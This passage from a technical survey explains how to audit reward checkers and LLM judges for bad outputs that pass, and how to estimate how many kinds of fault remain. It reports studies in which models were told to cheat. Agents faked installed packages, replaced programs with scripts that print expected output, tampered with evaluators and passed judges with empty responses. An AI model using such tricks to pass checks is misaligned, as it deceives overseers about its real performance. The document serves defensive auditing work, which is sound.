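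Coverage suits an auditor who plans to repair the checker, since a tenth example of a known fault is little help. The results then depend heavily on the similarity measure. Bansal and Weld used word counts and raw pixels, but two programs can have almost no text in common and still exploit the same missing test. If group A also contained misses with a different cause, the search in the example would never return to the group to find them. It would also give full credit for a first miss in group C even if the other 49 answers were correct.

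The method can run without confidence scores if c(x) and the initial estimated chance of error are the same for every item. Bansal and Weld tried equal initial estimates, and the results were worse on all four datasets than with initial estimates based on confidence.

### Asking people to contradict a rule

*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) again let people write new examples, but guided their search. A program first learns short rules that approximate when the classifier gives a confident verdict. For film reviews, one rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive.

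A worker then sees a review that fits the rule. If the review is really negative, the worker reports it as an error. If it is positive, the worker edits it until it is negative but still fits the rule, such as "The best part was the closing credits." A worker who can't do this rejects the task. A bandit algorithm keeps a running estimate of how often each rule leads to an error and uses it to choose the next rule.

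After costs, the method scored 67.5% higher than the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well, so the gain didn't come from how the method chose them. Using rules improved results greatly on two datasets but not on film reviews, where the rules were only 60.7% precise. When a rule describes the classifier badly, people search in the wrong place. The classifiers were also simple word-count models trained on deliberately biased data, and short rules may describe a modern judge model much less well.

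Hunters don't have to learn a test suite's rules, because they can read them in the code, and there is no confidence score to consider. An auditor can show a hunter the three tests for a programming problem and ask for a wrong program that passes. Access to the checker's code also helps when the hunters are language models. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked models to cheat on 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23.2% of attempts without seeing the checker's code and in 83.3% with it. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 69.9% and 99.3%. However, a policy that can't read the checker's code during training may never produce many of the outputs that such a search finds.

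A judge model's rules are not written down, so someone has to infer them. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) looked for features that drive the preferences of three judge models. They used more than 27,000 pairs of responses and did not start from a list of suspected biases. They got the most interpretable features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a text's numerical representation into separate concepts. An auditor could turn each feature into a rule and ask hunters for a bad answer that has the feature.

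*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates something close to this for reward models, which give graded scores. A language model proposes mechanisms behind the scores of 50 pairs of responses, and a filter tests them on altered responses. Six possible biases passed the filter. GPT-4o then rewrote the worse response in a pair to add one of these features without improving its substance. A hunter can learn from this what raises the score, but for a pass/fail judge the hunter still has to find out whether the increase is enough to pass.

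### Language models as hunters

People can edit a film review in a minute but, as Han and colleagues point out, can't easily create new images to specification. A long series of commands by an agent is also hard to write by hand, and language models have an obvious advantage at this task.

In an early comparison, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, gave confident errors by smaller classifiers to people and to GPT-3.5. Both had to explain the error, suggest a different cause that might produce other errors, and write new examples of each. After retraining on GPT-3.5's examples, the classifiers made 22.37% fewer confident errors, compared with 15.78% fewer with people's examples. GPT-3.5's examples cost less than a tenth as much, though people did better on some tasks that were familiar to them. These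 figures measure the effect of retraining rather than the number of errors found, and a test suite doesn't learn from examples. The written explanations would still help in deciding where to search for more errors.

Zeng and colleagues ran a much larger search for reward checkers' errors, in effect Beat the Machine with language models as the players. They told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them, and did not show them the checkers' code. The models passed in 4,848 attempts. A judge model classed 75% of these as cheating and the rest as honest solutions, so without the judge a quarter of the reported misses would have been false. They found that 409 tasks (22%) were open to cheating.

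The researchers checked the first 49 of those tasks by hand and found that the judge was right about all of them. If they had picked the 49 at random, this would put the share of wrongly flagged tasks below about 6%.

Agents cheated successfully 3,632 times on the 409 tasks, nearly nine times per task, but this count does not distinguish repeated tricks from new ones. Some tasks had more than one fault. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display that reports three screen sizes. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, others started a dummy process with the expected name, and others replaced the program that reports screen sizes with a script that prints the three expected lines. A repair that stops one of these tricks may not stop the others.

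For KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing faster programs for graphics processors, Zeng and colleagues gave their agents shared notes to avoid finding the same tricks repeatedly. An agent working on one task could read about attacks that had worked on others. This serves much the same purpose as the coverage objective, but doesn't need a similarity measure or a confidence score. They tested individual design choices on Terminal Bench, where the agents had no shared notes, so it is unclear how much effort the notes saved.

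Searching with a fixed list of known tricks can also underestimate how often a checker can be fooled. On the original Terminal Bench tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol cheated successfully in 88.2% of attempts with a list of eight published tricks and in 43.5% without it. Zeng and colleagues then moved the checkers into a separate container that agents could not modify, which blocked many of those tricks. The model's success rate fell to 3.9% with the list, but only to 19.9% without it.

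## Generating bad outputs automatically to test the checker

If a program deliberately writes wrong outputs, a search can avoid much of the work of judging them. For example, if the task is to add 17 and 25 and the program gives 43 as its final answer, nobody has to judge whether the output is wrong. Software engineers use a similar method called fuzzing, in which one program feeds another many odd inputs and records what happens. Ray applied fuzzing to reward checkers and ran a second, stricter checker on the same outputs.

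### Two checkers on the same outputs

Ray's procedure starts from tasks with known answers. For each task, a program fills in templates. Some give the right answer in an unusual form, such as an equivalent fraction. Others give a wrong answer, such as a number that is slightly off. The template determines whether each output is labelled right or wrong. The deployed checker and the stricter checker then judge every output, and the auditor reads the ones that only the deployed checker accepts.

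Suppose the task is 17 + 25, and the deployed checker has one of the bugs on Ray's list: it treats the first number in the response as the answer. The stricter checker reads only the number after the words "Final answer". Five invented outputs would give these results:

| Output | Label | Deployed checker | Stricter checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer: 42 | right | pass | pass |
| Final answer: 43 | wrong | fail | fail |
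| 42 looks too low. Final answer: 43 | wrong | pass | fail |
| 17 + 25 is 42. Final answer: 42 | right | fail | pass |
| It comes to 42. | depends on the task | pass | fail |

The auditor would read the third and fifth outputs. The third is a miss, and the fifth is bad only if the task required a marked final answer. The fourth is a good output that the deployed checker rejects because it takes 17 as the answer.

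The label alone exposes the third output. The stricter checker helps the auditor see what the deployed one lacks, here a rule for finding the final answer. It can also screen outputs that have no label, such as samples from the policy. But if both checkers have the same fault, they will both pass an unlabelled bad output, and the auditor will never read it.

Without labels, many disagreements will also come from correct answers written in a form that one checker can't handle. Gupta and Joshi cite Xin's audit, in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all of which were mathematically identical to the reference.

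### Planted bugs and an existing library

Ray first tested the method on checkers with deliberate bugs. Each of ten runs used 200 mathematics outputs, 120 of them wrong. On average, the buggy checker accepted 83% of the wrong outputs and the stricter one accepted none. Other buggy checkers accepted 87% of wrong tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to another program) and 56% of wrong short programs.

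Ray planted the bugs behind these figures and also chose the templates, many of which target those bugs. When Ray added the missing checks one at a time, requiring a marked final answer cut the accepted wrong outputs from 100 of 120 to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the other 28. The missing rule about marked answers accounted for 72 of the 100 misses, so the miss rate would have been much lower with fewer templates aimed at that rule. The experiment shows that the method can find faults of this sort, but not how common they are in checkers that people use.

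How quickly the search finds a miss also depends on the templates. Ray ran 100 trials in which a program tried mathematics templates from a fixed pool and saw only the reward. The program found a miss within two tries in 94 trials. Random choice would do equally well if about three quarters of the templates produced misses, since 1 − 0.25² is about 94%.

Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source library, on 100 outputs. It accepted all 40 correct ones and 10 of the 60 labelled wrong. All ten were correct but unmarked answers, as described earlier, which count as misses only if the task requires a marker. The library may also have faults that no template triggered.

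### Outputs that the checker can't read

Ray also ran jsonschema, a library that checks whether structured data has the required fields and types, on 80 wrong tool calls. It accepted none of them, but only because it could not parse any, so it never checked their fields against the requirements. It would probably have rejected correct calls in the same format too, but the set contained none to test this.

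A checker should get no credit for rejecting unreadable outputs, because those rejections are no evidence that it can distinguish a bad output from a good one. They are also a poor guide to how it would perform in training. A policy gets no reward for unreadable outputs, so training pushes it towards readable ones, and this test did not measure how the library handles those.

Ray therefore reports coverage, the share of outputs that the checker could parse, alongside the share it accepted. The miss rate can also be recalculated using only the outputs that the checker could parse. Math-verify parsed 90 of its 100 outputs. All 40 correct outputs passed, so the ten it couldn't parse were all wrong. It accepted 10 of the 50 wrong outputs it could parse, which gives a miss rate of 20% instead of 17%. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong outputs, but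 it could parse only 36 of them. For jsonschema, the recalculated rate is undefined because it parsed none of the wrong outputs.

Testing the checker on correct outputs in every format helps show whether it rejects outputs because of their format. If it also rejects the correct outputs in a format, its rejections of bad outputs in that format aren't evidence that it can detect errors.

### Wrong patches written by a model

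Wrong patches are harder to produce from a template than wrong sums, because each patch has to fit a particular bug and pass particular tests. Rajan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write the patches, and ran each one with the benchmark's own test runner. In the first round, a patch meant to be wrong passed on 9 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two more rounds, in which the model was given the logs of its failures, raised the total to 14. The audit cost $6.04 in model fees, or about 12 cents per task.

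These labels are weaker than those from a template. Excluding the three tasks described earlier, where only the correct fix had passed, leaves 11 tasks (22.4%).

Rajan also gave the model one attempt at each of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym. One model request failed and three patches could not be applied, leaving 16 tasks with a decisive result. The patch passed on four of these (25%). Rajan calls this a lower bound, since further attempts might have succeeded on more tasks. But with only 16 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 50%. The count would also be lower if any of the passing patches were actually correct.

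As noted earlier, such figures depend on the attacker and are not the rate at which a policy's passing outputs are bad.

### A 14-point gap across 134 submissions

Rajan then looked for signs that real coding agents benefit from weak tests, using public records of which tasks each of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed. On average, a submission's pass rate was 25.64 percentage points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on the 35 unflagged ones. The gap fell to 14.14 points (95% interval 11.80 to 16.48) when Rajan compared tasks that human developers had rated as similarly difficult. The gap was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions. Rajan takes this as evidence that models produce wrong patches that pass the tests, and do so more often on flagged tasks.

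The interval is much too narrow because the calculation treats the submissions as independent. It gives each submission the weight

w = 1 / (σ² + τ²),

where σ² is the sampling variance of that submission's gap and τ² is the variance between the submissions' true gaps. The standard error of the average is 1/√Σw. In this case the estimate of τ² is zero, so the standard error is roughly σ/√134. The reported interval extends 2.34 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 1.2 points and a σ of about 14.

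Dividing by √134 assumes that each submission faced a fresh set of tasks, but they all faced the same 49. If the 14 flagged tasks happen to be easy, they are easy for nearly every submission, so adding submissions won't average out the error. In the extreme case, where all the error is shared, the interval would be 14 plus or minus 27 points.

A more realistic calculation starts from each task's average pass rate over all the submissions. If these averages have a standard deviation of s between tasks, the standard error of the gap is

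s √(1/14 + 1/35) ≈ 0.32s.

With s at 30 points, the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 33. It excludes zero only if s is below about 23 points, which would be low for a benchmark where nearly every agent solves some tasks and hardly any solve others. (This ignores the grouping by difficulty, which would reduce the spread within groups but also leave fewer tasks in each comparison.)

Rajan also points out that the gap varies no more between submissions than sampling error would predict. Shared tasks would also produce this agreement. If the 134 gaps were independent, with an average of 14 points and an error of 14 points each, only about 113 would be positive. In fact 123 were, which suggests that the submissions' errors are correlated.

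Even a real gap might only mean that the flagged tasks are easier. Adjusting for the developers' difficulty ratings removed almost half of the original gap, and a finer measure of difficulty might remove more. Rajan reasonably decided against using the models' own pass rates as that measure, because weak tests inflate them, but this leaves only the developers' ratings. The flags may also favour easy tasks, since the attacker triggered three of them by writing the correct fix.

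A higher pass rate can come from more correct patches or from the checker passing more incorrect ones. Finding out which requires examining the patches that passed.

### Stronger tests for patches that passed

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents in SWE-bench Verified's public ranking, then wrote stronger tests and ran the patches again.

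To find gaps in the tests, a language model altered the reference fix to create plausible wrong patches. Three models voted on whether each altered patch behaved differently from the reference. When a patch judged wrong still passed the tests, another model call produced a test to reject it. The new tests rejected at least one submitted patch on 198 of the 500 tasks before this step and on 251 after it.

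In one task, a patch had to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 submitted patches that left out the conversion passed.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues found by hand that some of the new tests, covering 53 tasks, were too strict because they required details specific to the reference fix. The count of 2,184 comes from correcting those tests. Leaving the 53 tasks out instead reduces it to 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

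Some of the remaining rejections may be mistakes, since Zhang could verify only about half of the programs that stronger tests rejected. The count also leaves out any bad patches that pass the new tests. Still, it is better evidence than Rajan's pass rates that real agents produce bad patches that checkers miss, because it comes from testing those agents' patches.

### How much a search overlooks

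In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs that would break a particular program. Each target program had passed a dataset's tests for a competition problem but failed the official tests. An attack succeeded if it found a legal input that the reference solution handled and the target did not.

DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs, GPT-5-Mini 51.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 35.7%. With its reasoning mode turned off, DeepSeek broke only 23.8%. Every program was already known to be wrong, so each one a model failed to break was a miss. Even the best model missed more than a third. This miss rate can't be measured without knowing beforehand which programs are wrong.

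A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is correct. Suppose 20% of the programs that pass a test suite are bad, and an attack breaks 65% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. About 8% of the programs that survive will still be bad.

Shi and colleagues also attacked the code that judges a program's output on problems with many valid answers. A language model tried wrong outputs that looked valid, to see if the code would accept them, and valid outputs in unusual forms, to see if it would reject them. On 1,000 of these problems, the dataset's tests at first rejected 82.2% of wrong programs. Repairing the code that judges outputs and the code that screens inputs raised this to 84.0%, and adding new test inputs raised it to about 96%.

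Removing test inputs that the problem didn't allow briefly made the results slightly worse, because some wrong programs had been failing only on those inputs. As with unreadable tool calls, the earlier results had counted some bad outputs as caught when the checker had rejected them for the wrong reason.

### Judges that accept responses with no answer

The simplest bad output for testing a judge model is a response that contains no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such responses, each containing only punctuation or a stock opening. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and the response, and decided whether the response was correct. The questions came from five datasets, three of them in mathematics.

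| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not given |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not given |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

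The third column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset. General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models trained specifically to check answers. The last column is based on 500 ordinary responses that people had also judged.

A checker's agreement with people on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of whether it will accept empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted empty responses more than four times as often. The 500 ordinary responses came from a model answering the problems, so they would rarely include an empty one.

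Acceptance rates also varied by dataset. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1% of the empty responses on a general dataset but 28% on competition mathematics. GPT-o1 accepted fewer than 1% on competition mathematics but 18% on grade-school problems. An auditor should therefore test a judge on the tasks it will grade.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes did not reliably help. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

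This test needs no adjudicator, because a judge that passes an empty response is always wrong. But a judge can reject all ten responses and still accept a fluent wrong solution. The judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem after a training run collapsed, but a program can also search for responses that fool a judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Li, Wu and Liu searched a judge's own output distribution for text that would change its verdict. With the text they found, judges accepted more than 90% of wrong responses in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With more realistic text, judges based on Llama accepted 27.5% to 58%, and those based on Qwen and Gemma accepted at most 23%. The lower figures are probably more relevant to training, since a policy is more likely to produce realistic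 text.

### Faults outside the answer check

A checker usually runs inside a larger system that sets up the task, lets the agent work and collects the result. Testing only the checker's verdicts can't reveal faults elsewhere in that system. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent audit the whole system for ten popular agent benchmarks. The coding agent reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

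Some evaluators shared an environment with the agent they were testing, and some benchmarks left reference answers where the agent could access them. Better tests don't protect against an agent that can change the results the evaluator reads.

The auditing agent planned the attacks after reading the evaluator's code, but the attacks could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. Wang and colleagues also note that some of the 219 flaws can be exploited only in combination with others, so the 219 are not all separate ways to cheat.

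### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they need, what they cost and which misses they tend to overlook:

| Method | What it needs | Cost | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with two checkers | known answers and a second checker | an ordinary computer | faults that no template targets |
| Model-written wrong patches | the tests, a reference fix and a way to run patches | $6.04 for the SWE-bench Verified audit | misses that the attacker doesn't think of |
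| Stronger tests for submitted patches | a reference fix and a stock of passing patches | $4.98 for each task with a rejected patch | bad patches that also pass the new tests |
| New inputs for accepted programs | a trusted solution and rules for legal inputs | repeated model calls for each program | a third or more of wrong programs |
| Empty responses to a judge | permission to query the judge | one query per response | wrong answers that have content |
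| Audit of the whole system | the evaluation code | an agent's work on each benchmark | ordinary mistakes by an honest agent |

Templates and empty responses are the obvious place to start, because they are easy to produce and the checker's verdicts on them need little or no review. A checker that fails these tests needs repair before anyone runs a harder search. The audit of the whole system is also worth doing early when the policy is an agent that can run commands, since one fault in the system can affect every task.

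The costs of the two patch methods are hard to compare. Rajan paid about 55 cents for each of the 11 tasks whose tests accepted a wrong patch, about a ninth of what Yu and colleagues paid per task. But the higher cost also covered new tests and checks of thousands of patches that agents had actually submitted.

Most of these methods depend on a reference answer or solution, so they inherit its errors. When a task has no reference, as in much open-ended writing, only the empty responses and the audit of the whole system are easy to apply.

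Yu and colleagues at least tested patches from agents trying to solve the task, whereas templates and attackers may produce outputs that are nothing like the policy's. An auditor who has logs of the policy's passing patches can run the stronger tests on those instead.

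## Grouping misses into kinds and judging how many remain

One fault in a checker can produce any number of misses. For example, a program could list wrong answers indefinitely that pass the loose tolerance Xin audited, and changing one number in the code would make the checker reject them all. The auditor has to group misses by cause to know what to repair. The groups also help estimate how many causes the search hasn't found.

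*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) illustrates how much grouping can shorten a list of findings. Its search across three models found 1,049 claims by AI meeting assistants that the meeting did not support. Removing duplicates left 1,047, which a language model sorted into only eight kinds. The largest, overconfident paraphrases of ambiguous wording, had 286 findings, and the smallest had 35.

### From similar outputs to a proposed cause

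The auditor first removes near-duplicates, such as copies of a wrong program with different variable names, then groups the remaining misses by similarity. A common method is to convert each miss into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and run a clustering program on the embeddings. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a system for diagnosing language models' errors, embeds each problem together with a description of the error, so the groups reflect what went wrong as well as the problem's subject.

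*FailureScope* (2026) grouped tasks that language models fail, and found that knowing which models fail a task helps more than knowing the task's wording. One could similarly group a checker's misses by which of several alternative checkers also pass them.

A language model can also compare misses two at a time. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), it compares the explanations, triggers and corrections of two agent failures to judge whether they share a mechanism. The system then writes a description of each group, and accepts the description only if it covers every failure in the group and excludes the most similar failures outside it. The auditor can keep the existing groups when new failures arrive. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) instructs a model to compare each new failure with the existing descriptions, then add it to a group, reword that group's description or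 open a new group.

People can help to name the cause of a miss. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, asked workers what an image classifier should have looked at and what it did look at. One classifier had labelled a kitchen a conference room because it relied on the chair and the ceiling, not the oven or the sink. The same two questions apply to a checker. The difference between a miss and the most similar bad output that the checker rejected may also reveal the cause. *ProbeLLM* similarly compares failures with nearby successes.

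### Testing the cause on new outputs

A description can fit every miss in a group and still be wrong, because the group contains only misses. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% makes the classifier look as if it fails on all such pictures. Similarly, someone who sees ten misses containing the word "approximately" might conclude that the word makes the checker accept wrong answers, even if the checker rejects hundreds of other wrong answers that contain it.

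The auditor therefore has to test the proposed cause on new outputs. If the cause is right, bad outputs that have it should pass the checker, and versions altered to remove it should fail. *TRUE* (2026) tests suspected causes of reasoning errors by adding them to problems that a model solved and removing them from problems that it got wrong.

Suppose a checker has two of the faults described earlier. It reads the first number in a response as the answer, and it allows a difference of one part in ten thousand. A search finds three misses:

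| Miss | Output | Correct answer | Number the checker reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Final answer: 12,001 | 12,000 | 12,001 |
| B | 42 looks too low. Final answer: 43 | 42 | 42 |
| C | Final answer: 0.33333 | exactly 1/3 | 0.33333 |

A and B are both one too high, so a program that groups misses by type of error would probably put them together and leave C out. The auditor might then wrongly propose that the checker accepts any answer that is off by one. The checker rejects a plain "Final answer: 43" when the correct answer is 42.

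Further tests separate the two faults. "42 looks too low. Final answer: 7" passes and "Final answer: 43, not 42" fails, so B depends on which number comes first. The auditor then tries a problem whose answer is 50,000 and finds that 50,004 passes but 50,006 fails, which suggests that the tolerance causes A. The tolerance also explains C, since 0.33333 is within one part in ten thousand of 1/3, while 0.333 is not and fails. Although A and C look nothing alike, the auditor groups them together and keeps B separate.

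The auditor can confirm the result with a trial repair. If the auditor removes only the tolerance in a copy of the checker, A and C fail but B still passes. Some misses have both causes. For example, the output "It is near 12,000. Final answer: 12,001" will pass until the auditor repairs both faults. *ProbeAgent* allows for such cases by letting a failure match several descriptions, or none.

### How often programs recover the true groups

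To measure how well a program finds groups of errors, researchers need to know the true groups, so they often create them. For *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings, each with a model that did badly on at least one known group. Their method found 36% of these groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. For photographs, it also ranked thousands of phrases as possible names for each group, and put the right one first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model did badly. The researchers warn that such tools can give a false sense of security when a model also fails on groups that the tool doesn't find.

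Plumb and colleagues created blind spots by training classifiers on deliberately mislabelled images. Four methods found between 43% and 88% of the blind spots on simple drawings of squares, circles and other shapes. On real photographs, they found only 9% to 48%, even under a looser definition of success. All four did worse when a model had more blind spots, and many of their failures came from merging several true blind spots into one group. An auditor who merges a checker's misses in the same way may fix one cause and believe the whole group is fixed.

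Language models now write much more readable descriptions of groups, but a group with a readable description may not correspond to a cause. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, all but one of the 1,049 findings fitted one of the eight kinds, but that could be because the kinds are very broad. The label "overconfident paraphrase" describes an error but not what triggers it. The number of kinds can also depend on the analyst. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) clustered 700 descriptions of failures by teams of language models into 16 themes. It chose 16 because that was the smallest number at which each cluster came mainly from one type of task. Another criterion could have given a different number.

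A ready-made list of kinds may not fit the misses a search finds. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives the kinds from each system's own logs, on the grounds that no fixed list anticipates every specialised failure.

Known groups also allow a stricter test of these methods. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) used existing labels to identify types of problem that a model often got wrong, then tried to rediscover them by prompting and by clustering. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) applied the idea to cheating on coding tasks. A detector wrote a free-text description of any cheating it found in a group of agent logs, and a judge model matched the description to a list of known kinds.

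### The chance that the next miss is a new kind

Suppose a search has produced 120 confirmed misses, and the auditor has sorted them into 14 kinds:

| Times found | Kinds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 6 | 6 |
| Twice | 3 | 6 |
| Three times or more | 5 | 108 |

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a problem of this sort while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. They estimated the chance that the next find is a new kind as f₁/n, where n is the number of finds and f₁ is the number of kinds found exactly once (singletons). Here the estimate is 6/120, or 5%.

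Six of the 120 misses are the only ones of their kind. Each of those six would have revealed a new kind if it had come last.

The 5% is the chance that the next miss is of a new kind. If the 120 misses took 3,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind is 6/3,000, or 0.2%. The 5% estimate is imprecise because only six kinds appeared exactly once, and a rough 95% interval for it runs from zero to about 11%.

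*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) applies the formula to fuzzing by treating a test campaign like a wildlife survey, in which each type of program behaviour is a species. It also estimates how many types remain unseen.

### How many kinds remain

That estimate comes from the statistician Anne Chao, and uses f₂, the number of kinds found exactly twice. The number of unseen kinds is at least about

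f₁² / (2f₂),

which is 6²/(2 × 3), or 6. The checker would then have at least 20 kinds of miss, of which the search has found 14.

The formula comes from assuming that the search finds each rare kind λ times on average. By the Poisson distribution, the expected numbers of kinds found zero, one and two times are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the middle term and dividing by twice the last gives 1, the term for the unseen kinds. If some kinds are easier to find than others, the true number of unseen kinds tends to be higher than the formula gives, so the result is a lower bound. The kinds in the example clearly differ in this way, since five of them account for 108 of the 120 misses.

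The estimate depends heavily on the grouping. If the auditor wrongly merges two singletons, f₁ falls to 4 and f₂ rises to 4, so the estimate drops from 6 unseen kinds to 2. If the auditor instead splits one of the kinds found twice into two singletons, the estimate rises to 16. Biologists also find grouping difficult. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time when judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

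Having two teams search independently gives another estimate of how many kinds remain. Suppose one team finds 10 kinds and the other finds 8, with 5 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 10 kinds, so if it also found half of all the kinds, there are 16. Together the teams have found 13, which leaves about three. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of kinds they have in common.

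This estimate assumes that each team is equally likely to find a kind whether or not the other team found it. In practice, both teams will find the easy kinds. Suppose there are 4 easy kinds, which both teams always find, and 24 hard ones, of which one team finds 6 at random and the other finds 4. On average, the teams share one hard kind. They again have 10 and 8 kinds with 5 in common, so the estimate is still 16, but the true total is 28. If the teams divide the work between them, they overlap less than independent teams would, and the estimate is too high.

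### How an adaptive search distorts the estimates

Good–Turing and Chao's formula assume that each find is an independent draw and that each kind's chance of appearing stays the same. Hunters learn as they go, which breaks both assumptions. The bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues returns to groups that have produced misses, so it tends to find more misses of the kinds it has already found. That leaves few kinds seen only once, which makes the estimates too low.

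The shared notes that Zeng and colleagues gave their agents have the opposite effect, because they discourage repeats. If no agent ever repeats a trick, every kind appears only once and the Good–Turing estimate is 100%, however few kinds remain unfound. Böhme says that the framework does not apply to test programs designed to find something new with every input.

Adaptive searches can also make sudden advances. Böhme ran AFL, a fuzzer that keeps inputs that reach new code and builds new ones from them. Just before the sixth hour, the number of program paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, then rose sharply. The estimated share of paths found fell steeply and took about 12 hours to recover. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially understate this type of fuzzer's chance of finding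 something new, so an engineer who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early.

Discoveries that arrive together can have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the 100th run of a program is the first to enter a rarely used part of the code. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the Good–Turing estimate is 10.21, impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs with at least one singleton, which gives 3 out of 100. A checker search needs the same correction when one attempt can expose several kinds of miss, for instance by gaining access to the checker's files.

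An auditor can reduce these problems by finishing with a search in which the hunters' instructions stay fixed, nobody shares notes and each attempt starts afresh. Böhme's framework allows a search to favour some inputs over others, as long as that bias stays constant. The auditor can also predict how many new kinds of miss the next batch will contain and compare the prediction with the actual number.

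Even then, the estimates cover only misses that this search can produce and this adjudicator can recognise. Böhme gives the example of a phone app fault that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find it. The figures also don't measure how often the policy produces each kind of miss.

### Planting misses to test the search

A search may find few misses because the checker is sound or because the search is weak. To tell the difference, someone other than the hunters can plant faults in a copy of the checker that is never used for training, confirm that each fault lets a bad output through, and see how many the hunters find. If the hunters are searching logs, the organiser can instead add outputs to the logs that are known to be bad but pass the checker. Both methods also test the adjudicator, because a planted miss counts as found only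 when the adjudicator confirms it.

If the hunters find 8 of 10 planted faults and 14 natural kinds of miss, and the natural kinds are as hard to find as the planted faults, there are about 14/0.8, or 17 or 18, natural kinds in all. But ten planted faults give only a very rough estimate of the share the search finds. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%, which puts the total between about 14 and 32. Even if the search found all ten, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 74% of such faults, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. To raise that to 90%, it would have to find 29 out of 29.

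Software testers have long planted faults in programs to measure their tests, a method called mutation analysis. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the number of planted faults the tests miss is a valid way to rank programs by how many defects remain, though it doesn't give the number of defects. The argument assumes that tests able to catch small planted faults will also catch larger real ones.

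Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, especially if the person who plants them knows the hunters' methods. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether their planted blind spots resemble natural ones. With photographs, their models learned all the intended blind spots in only 65 of 90 configurations. A better option is for the organiser to restore bugs already fixed in the checker, provided the hunters haven't seen the fixes.

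### When to stop

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, mention a simple policy of stopping a fuzzer when discoveries fall below a set rate, such as 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. This policy can end a search during a pause before a surge of discoveries, like the one in Böhme's AFL run. Another proposal is to wait until as many kinds have been found twice as have been found once, on the theory that adaptation has little effect by then. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, describe a plan to test this on programs where the right answer is known. The search in the example has not reached that point, since it has found six kinds once and three kinds twice.

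A stopping rule can also come from costs. Let c be the cost of finding and confirming one more miss, and v the value of learning about a new kind. The next miss is worth its cost as long as

(f₁/n) × v > c.

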